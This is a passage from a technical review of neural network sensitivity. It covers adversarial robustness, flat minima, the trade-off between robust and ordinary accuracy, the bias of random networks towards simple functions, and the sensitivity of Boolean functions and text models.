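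$$F(x) = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{k\,\in\,+} x_k\Big) - \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{k\,\in\,-} x_k\Big),$$

where the sums run over the clusters of the positive and negative class. Suppose there are 50 clusters in each class, and the input is the centre of a positive cluster, so one coordinate is 1 and the rest are 0. Lowering every positive coordinate by 0.01 and raising every negative one by 0.01 reduces $F$ from 1 to 0. The length of this change is only 0.1, or $1/\sqrt{K}$.

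Their alternative raises the ReLU's output to a power $p$ and rescales it by the size of the unit's weights. They expect networks with $p$ of at least 3 to learn each cluster separately. The corresponding classifier applies the ReLU and the power to each coordinate before adding the results. With $p = 2$, used here to simplify the arithmetic, the same change only reduces the output from 1 to about 0.975. Many tiny contributions no longer add up to a large one, and flipping the answer takes a change of about 0.71, however many clusters there are.

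Min and Vidal prove these distances for the two idealised classifiers. They conjecture that training finds these classifiers, and support this with a partial analysis and experiments with ten clusters. The new activation also made networks more robust when they classified handwritten digits as odd or even, and test accuracy rose slightly. Robustness therefore depends on how well the architecture fits the structure of the data, and improving robustness does not always reduce accuracy.

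### Do stable minima rule out adversarial examples?

Ma and Ying claim that stable minima are robust near the training points. This does not contradict the results on fragile networks, because those results assume infinitely small training steps, which do not limit sharpness. Those results also use a different loss.

The difficulty with Ma and Ying's claim is the size of the guarantee. For ordinary linear stability ($k = 1$ in their notation), and leaving out a factor of $\sqrt{d}$ that this case does not need, their bound becomes

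$$|f(x)-f(x_i)| \le C\,\frac{\|W\|}{\min_i\|x_i\|}\left(2\sqrt{\frac{nN}{\alpha}}+1\right)\|x-x_i\|.$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples, $N$ the number of weights, and $C$ a limit on how much the parameter gradient grows near the solution. For 50,000 images of length 55, a million weights, a learning rate of 0.1, a first-layer norm of 2 and $C = 1$, the guarantee allows the output to change by up to 51,000 times the length of the input change. If the labels are 0 and 1, it rules out only adversarial changes shorter than about 0.00001.

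The limit on flatness for small batches is much stronger, but in the earlier FashionMNIST example it still allowed a change of about 2 per cent of an image's length to move the output by about 1. So a network at a stable minimum can still have adversarial examples very close to a typical training image.

*Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) found a strong correlation between flatness and robustness among networks trained to resist adversarial changes. However, it measured the flatness of the loss on adversarially changed inputs, and some activation functions improved flatness without clearly improving robustness.

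Badger answers the objection differently, arguing that a network becomes insensitive only to the kinds of change that occur between training examples of the same class, and that adversarial changes are extremely rare among these. The linear classifier for clustered data fits this description. When $d = 3{,}072$, moving from one cluster centre to another of the same class covers a distance of 78 and does not change the output. With nine clusters, moving the input 18 along the gradient takes it to the boundary. The gradient is perpendicular to every difference between centres of the same class.

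But the reply does not work for Badger's theorem, which concerns small input changes in general. The repaired proof showed that an input change has the same effect as a matching change in the weights of a fully connected first layer. With a first-layer norm of 2 and an image of length 55, an adversarial change of length 1 matches a weight change of length at most 0.04. An adversarial example close to a training image therefore shows that the loss on that image is not stable in Badger's sense.

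Badger's reply therefore narrows the claim from sensitivity in general to sensitivity to differences within a class. This narrower claim may well be right, but testing it requires choosing the relevant directions before measuring sensitivity. Otherwise, one could dismiss any harmful change as a kind that the network had not seen. Mixing training images of the same class, as in the 2020 competition, tests the claim more directly than a Jacobian norm does.

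### The trade-off with accuracy

Adversarial training tries to remove the fragility directly. At each step, it searches for the change $\delta$ within a set limit that raises the loss most, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the changed input:

$$\min_w\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta}\, L(x+\delta,\, y;\, w)\Big]$$

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found that adversarial training improved accuracy on unaltered images when training data were scarce, especially on handwritten digits, but reduced it when data were plentiful. Jacobian penalties showed a similar pattern in some experiments.

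They also prove that a trade-off between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack can exist even with unlimited data. In their model, the label is ±1 and one input coordinate equals the label 95 per cent of the time. Each of the other coordinates is weakly related to the label, with a mean of $\eta$ times the label and a variance of 1. With 10,000 weak coordinates and $\eta = 0.03$, their average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9 per cent of the time. An attacker who can change every coordinate by 0.06 can reverse the mean, which reduces accuracy to 0.1 per cent. A classifier that uses only the first coordinate keeps its 95 per cent accuracy under this attack. Any classifier with 99 per cent ordinary accuracy in this model has at most 19 per cent accuracy under such an attack.

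The result depends on how one limits the attacker. If the limit is on the total length of the change, the averaging classifier is typically more robust, because a change must have length 3 to reach its boundary, compared with 1 for the other classifier. Its Jacobian norm, relative to the size of its output, is also a third of the other classifier's. Tsipras and colleagues therefore show a conflict between accuracy and resistance to many small coordinated changes, but not between accuracy and a low Jacobian norm.

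Adversarial training still lowers accuracy on unperturbed inputs in practice. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, with ordinary models. The last column of the table includes only adversarially trained models for which the accuracy of an ordinary model with exactly the same architecture was available.

| Dataset | Limit on the change | Most robust model, unaltered images | Most robust model, under attack | Average loss of ordinary accuracy |
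|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 gray levels per pixel value | 93.6% | 75.3% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10 | Length 0.5, pixel values from 0 to 1 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 gray levels per pixel value | 75.1% | 44.8% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet | 4 gray levels per pixel value | 78.8% | 62.1% | 8.5 points |

These models withstand small changes much better than ordinary ones but usually make more mistakes on unaltered images, so making a network less sensitive does not in general make it more accurate. The size of the drop in accuracy is uncertain, because Bunzel took the ordinary accuracies from published sources that used different training recipes. Some of the robust models also had extra training data, which may make the drop look smaller than it is.

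The newest model in that comparison dates from 2024, but later work has not removed the trade-off. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) describes a CIFAR-10 experiment in which training an existing method against stronger attacks raised accuracy under attack from 50.7 to 50.9 per cent but lowered ordinary accuracy from 82.1 to 77.6 per cent. *Robust Alignment* (2026) reports a higher average of the two accuracies on CIFAR-100 than nine earlier methods achieved.

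## Is low sensitivity there before training, and when does it hurt?

According to the chain of claims, gradient descent makes networks insensitive. A rival explanation is that most settings of the weights already give an insensitive function, so almost any method of fitting the training data would tend to find one. This resembles Badger's basin-size argument, but it depends on how many weight settings compute each function instead of how many starting points lead to each minimum. Researchers often test the idea on strings of bits, where the smallest change to an input is a single flipped bit.

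### Sensitivity for strings of bits

The sensitivity of a function $f$ at a string $x$ of $n$ bits is the number of single-bit flips that change its output. Averaging over all $2^n$ strings gives

$$s(f) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_x \#\{\,i : f(x) \neq f(x^{\oplus i})\,\},$$

where $x^{\oplus i}$ is $x$ with bit $i$ flipped. Dividing by $n$ gives the normalised sensitivity, which is the probability that a random flip of a random string changes the output.

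The majority function outputs whichever bit is more common. With three bits, no single flip changes its output at 000 or 111. At each of the other six strings, two of the three possible flips change it, so its average sensitivity is 6 × 2/8 = 1.5. Parity, which records whether the number of ones is odd, changes with every flip, so its average sensitivity is 3.

| Function | Average sensitivity, 3 bits | Average sensitivity, 21 bits |
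|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 |
| Copy of the first bit | 1 | 1 |
| Majority | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| Random outputs (expected value) | 1.5 | 10.5 |
| Parity | 3 | 21 |

### What random networks compute

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) studied a network with seven input bits and two hidden layers of 40 ReLUs. The network can compute almost all of the $2^{128}$ possible functions of seven bits. They drew random weights up to ten billion times and counted how often each function appeared. If all functions were equally likely, practically none would have appeared twice. Instead, the $r$-th most common function had a probability of about $1/(88.7\,r)$, so the most common one accounted for about 1 per cent of all random networks. The common functions had short descriptions and were also simpler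 by two measures based on bit flips.

Suppose we keep drawing random weights until a network fits the training data. This rules out the functions that do not fit but leaves the relative odds of the others unchanged. If one fitting function is a million times as common as another among random networks, we are a million times as likely to end up with it.

This leads to a bound on the test error. Let $P$ be the probability that a random network fits all $m$ training examples. With probability at least $1-q$, the expected test error $\epsilon$ of a network chosen in this way satisfies

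$$-\ln(1-\epsilon) \le \frac{\ln(1/P) + \ln(2m/q)}{m-1}.$$

With 10,000 examples and two classes, a function with random outputs fits with probability $2^{-10{,}000}$, and the bound is about 50 per cent, no better than guessing. If $P$ is $e^{-1{,}400}$, which is much larger but still tiny, the bound is about 13 per cent.

Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated $P$ for convolutional networks on two-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10. The resulting bounds on test error were 13.4 and 48.5 per cent, while the measured errors were 2.3 and 32.0 per cent. Applying the bound to trained networks assumes that SGD picks among the fitting functions in roughly the same proportions as random sampling. For functions of seven bits, they found close agreement using Adam and a modified form of SGD. However, when they sampled random weights with the variance measured after SGD training, the bounds for the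 larger networks rose above 50 per cent. They suggest that SGD may favour better solutions than random sampling does.

*Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* (De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd, 2018) proves that in a wide random ReLU network with $n$ input bits, the nearest string with a different class is on average at least $\sqrt{n/(2\pi\ln n)}$ flips away. The number of random flips needed to change the class grows in proportion to $n$, and was about $n/3$ in simulations. For $n = 784$, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, the lower bound is about 4.3 flips and the number of random flips is about 260. For a function with random outputs, the two distances are 1 and 2.

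A rough calculation explains both numbers. If the output typically has size 1, one flip changes it by about $2/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.07. Random flips partly cancel, so $h$ of them change it by about $2\sqrt{h/n}$, which reaches 1 after $n/4 = 196$ flips. The most effective of the 784 flips changes the output by about 0.26, so about four well-chosen flips change it by 1. Random networks therefore already have the gap between random and chosen changes that makes adversarial examples possible.

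The bias of random ReLU networks towards low sensitivity is more specific than a bias towards short descriptions. Parity has a very short description, but a random ReLU network computes it with probability exponentially small in $n$, because flipping any input bit changes the parity.

Training can lower sensitivity further where the data lie. De Palma and colleagues trained networks to classify black-and-white MNIST digits as odd or even, with an average test accuracy of 98.8 per cent. Around random strings, the nearest input with a different predicted class was still about 4.3 pixel flips away. Around test images, it was 10.5 flips away on average when the network was right and 2.3 when it was wrong. The larger distance around real digits must come from training.

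### Activation functions and depth

Some random networks are extremely sensitive. Jonasson (2026), in *Annealed correlation and quenched noise sensitivity in biased deep neural networks*, studies networks whose units output only the sign of their input, +1 or −1. If two inputs to a layer without biases differ in a share $x$ of their entries, the layer's outputs differ on average in a share

$$\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{x}.$$

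Suppose each layer has 10,000 units, and we flip one of 10,000 input bits. The share of entries that differ between the original and the flipped version grows from 0.01 per cent at the input to about 0.6 per cent after one layer, 5 per cent after two, 25 per cent after four and 46 per cent after eight. It approaches 50 per cent, where the two outputs are unrelated.

A ReLU passes on the size of a positive signal as well as its sign, which prevents the same amplification. De Palma and colleagues show that in a wide random ReLU network, the outputs for two inputs are at least as strongly correlated as the inputs themselves. Two inputs that differ in one bit out of 10,000 have a correlation of 0.9998, so the class changes with a probability of at most 0.6 per cent at any depth. Valle Pérez and colleagues likewise found that random ReLU networks computed simpler functions as depth increased beyond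 two hidden layers. The tanh function is smooth but flattens out for large inputs, where it resembles a sign function. For some weight and bias variances, the distance to a change of class in random tanh networks can shrink exponentially with depth.

Biases change how often two inputs get the same class, but they do not make deep sign networks stable. If each bias has the same variance as the weighted sum it is added to, any two different inputs get different classes in about 21 per cent of random networks, so flipping one bit is as likely to change the class as replacing the whole string. The figure is below 50 per cent only because a typical network gives about 88 per cent of all inputs the same class.

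Jonasson's theorem requires the depth to grow faster than $\ln\ln n$, which is only 2.2 for $n = 10{,}000$, and to stay below a limit that grows exponentially with $\sqrt{n}$. Shallower networks of sign units can be less sensitive. *Random spiking neural networks are stable and spectrally simple* (Araya, Datres and Kutyniok, 2025) shows that random networks of units that fire in binary pulses usually give the same answer when up to about $\sqrt{n}$ input bits change. Engineers seldom use sign activations because they make training hard, so Jonasson's result has little bearing on ordinary image classifiers. It does show that not all random deep networks have low sensitivity.

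Dherin and colleagues found that deeper networks start closer to the zero function. Whether they do depends on the scale of the initial weights. In a wide ReLU network without biases, if the weights into a layer from $H$ units have variance $v$, the layer multiplies the average squared signal by about $Hv/2$. With $v = 1/H$, the squared signal halves at each layer, so ten layers shrink it about a thousandfold. With $v = 2/H$ it stays about the same, and with $v = 1$ it grows by a factor of $H/2$ per layer, as in the formula by Forouzesh and colleagues. Shrinking all the outputs by the same factor lowers geometric complexity without changing any decision, so a network that starts near the zero function need not start as a simple classifier.

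### Fitting the data without gradient descent

A direct way to test the rival explanation is to draw weights at random until a network fits the training data. In *Loss landscape is all you need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues drew the weights of LeNet, a small convolutional network, at random between −1 and 1 and kept the networks that classified every training image correctly. The networks had more than 10,000 weights, but the training sets had only 2 to 32 images from two classes. If a random network were no better than a coin toss, fitting 16 images would take about 65,000 attempts on average, and fitting 32 would take about 4 billion.

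Chiang and colleagues compared random networks with SGD-trained networks that had a similar loss after normalising the weights. The two groups had similar test accuracy. Without matching the losses, the SGD-trained networks did much better, because few of the random networks had low losses.

*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) argues that starting SGD from weights between −1 and 1 puts it at a disadvantage. These weights give large logits, so the loss is tiny as soon as the network classifies every image correctly, and SGD practically stops. With 16 MNIST images of zeros and sevens, test accuracy was 82.8 per cent for random sampling, 83.6 per cent for SGD from these weights, and 96.3 per cent for SGD from standard starting weights. Guessing would give about 50 per cent, so in this very small task random sampling achieved about 70 per cent of the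 improvement over guessing that SGD achieved from standard weights.

Peleg and Hein also ran SGD from random networks that already fitted the data, and test accuracy improved in almost every case. They then measured margins by dividing the difference between the two logits by the largest input gradient of that difference at any training or test image. This removes the effect of logit scale. As networks got wider, these margins grew strongly with SGD but only slightly with random sampling, and accuracy clearly improved only with SGD. Gradient descent therefore seems to add to the insensitivity the architecture provides. Extra depth lowered accuracy with random sampling and either lowered it or left it unchanged with SGD, but the training sets were small, so this may not hold for larger ones.

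*Deep lifts*, a theoretical paper (Madhow and Wang, October 2026), explains how random sampling can work. It considers weights drawn uniformly from all those that fit the data. Let $p$ be the probability that random weights compute nearly the correct function. A network that is wrong on a share $\epsilon$ of inputs fits $n$ random examples with probability at most $e^{-\epsilon n}$. Such networks therefore make up at most about $e^{-\epsilon n}/p$ of those that fit, which is small once $\epsilon$ is well above $\ln(1/p)/n$.

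The probability $p$ is larger than one might expect if a small network can compute the correct function. Suppose $w$ units per layer are enough and the actual network has $D$ layers of $W$ units. It can use $w$ units in each layer and ignore the rest, so only the roughly $wW$ weights per layer that lead into the useful units must be nearly right. The other weights can take any value. With $w = 10$, $W = 1{,}000$ and $D = 10$, about 100,000 of the 10 million weights are constrained. If the small network has $d$ layers, the final bound on the share of wrong answers is about $wdWD/n$, ignoring logarithmic factors and the numbers of inputs and outputs.

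This bound still gets worse as the network gets wider. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) studies matrix factorisation, where a product of weight matrices has to reconstruct a simple matrix from incomplete measurements. It proves that, with linear or tanh units, widening the network eventually makes random sampling no better than ignoring the data. With linear units and normalised weights, adding layers makes random sampling approach perfect generalisation. Earlier theory shows that gradient descent can generalise well in such problems, so the architecture alone cannot always replace it.

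Sensitivity does not appear in the theorem by Madhow and Wang. The theorem also covers parity, given enough examples, because a small ReLU network can compute the parity of a fixed number of bits. Parity changes whenever any one bit is flipped, so a function can be highly sensitive and still be simple enough to learn.

### Tasks that depend on fine detail

On parity, a constant function has zero sensitivity and 50 per cent accuracy. No insensitive function can do much better. Suppose a function gets a share $a$ of all strings right. Flipping a bit always reverses the correct answer, so whenever the function gives the same output before and after a flip, exactly one of the two outputs is wrong. This can happen for at most a share $2(1-a)$ of flips, and therefore

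$$\text{normalised sensitivity} \ge 2a - 1.$$

A function needs a normalised sensitivity of at least 0.9 to reach 95 per cent accuracy. With a sensitivity of 0.2, it can be at most 60 per cent accurate.

Valle Pérez and colleagues found that a preference for simple functions can hurt generalisation. In their seven-bit networks, the error on unseen strings rose with the complexity of the correct function, including when they measured complexity by bit flips. When the correct function was completely random, the networks did no better than guessing, and sometimes worse.

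Transformers are particularly strongly biased towards insensitive functions. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* compares them with LSTMs. With random weights drawn from a wide range, −10 to 10, transformers were much more likely than LSTMs to be insensitive. With the smaller starting weights used in practice, both were insensitive, and transformers slightly more so. When trained on 1,000 strings of 40 bits with random labels, both became more sensitive as they fitted the labels, but transformers ended up much less sensitive than LSTMs.

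This preference helps when only a few bits matter. The parity of 4 bits out of 40 has a normalised sensitivity of 0.1, because flipping any of the other 36 bits has no effect. Transformers generalised almost perfectly on such functions even when 10 per cent of the training labels were wrong, while LSTMs overfitted. Earlier studies found that transformers did poorly on the parity of the whole string and that LSTMs did better.

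Low sensitivity also protects a model against noise that appears only after training. If each input bit flips with probability $p$, the error rises by at most $p$ times the model's average sensitivity. With an average sensitivity of 1.5 and a flip probability of 2 per cent, the error rises by at most 3 percentage points.

Noise in the training inputs is a different problem. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) flipped random bits in the training strings but kept the original labels, then tested the models on noise-free strings. On majorities of three or five bits, the median transformer beat the best of 300 LSTMs even at modest noise levels. But on randomly chosen functions of a few bits, transformers typically failed, even though their accuracy on noisy strings was close to the best possible.

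Consider a function of three bits that is 1 only for 111, and suppose noise flips each bit with probability 0.25. When the model sees 111, the probability that the original string was 111 is only $0.75^3$, or 42 per cent, so the best prediction is 0 even for 111. Always predicting 0 is therefore optimal on the noisy strings but wrong on one in eight clean ones. Peters and colleagues found that the best predictor for noisy inputs is rarely more sensitive than the correct function, so a preference for low sensitivity steers transformers towards that predictor instead of the correct function. LSTMs lack such a strong preference but also failed, so removing it would not be enough.

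### What sensitivity means for text

Text has no equivalent of making a pixel slightly brighter. A language model turns each word or part of a word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and one can differentiate the output with respect to those numbers, but most points between two embeddings correspond to no word. The scale of the embeddings is also arbitrary. In a model without normalisation at the input, multiplying all the embeddings by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 leaves every output unchanged but divides the gradient with respect to the embeddings by 10.

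Replacing or deleting whole words avoids these problems, and is closer to flipping bits. Whether the answer should change then depends on the word. In "the film was not good", replacing "film" with "movie" should not change whether the review is judged positive, but deleting "not" should. A model that ignored "not" would be less sensitive and less accurate. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers* reports that sensitivity also rose as models learned to judge the sentiment of film reviews, as expected if they were learning which words matter.

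Arithmetic is closer to parity, because changing any single digit in "17 + 25" changes the sum. A model that gives the same answer before and after such a change must be wrong at least once. Novak and colleagues' warning about tasks such as weather forecasting also applies here. Peters and colleagues expect language models trained on noisy text to struggle with arithmetic for this reason, but they are extrapolating from their experiments on bit strings.
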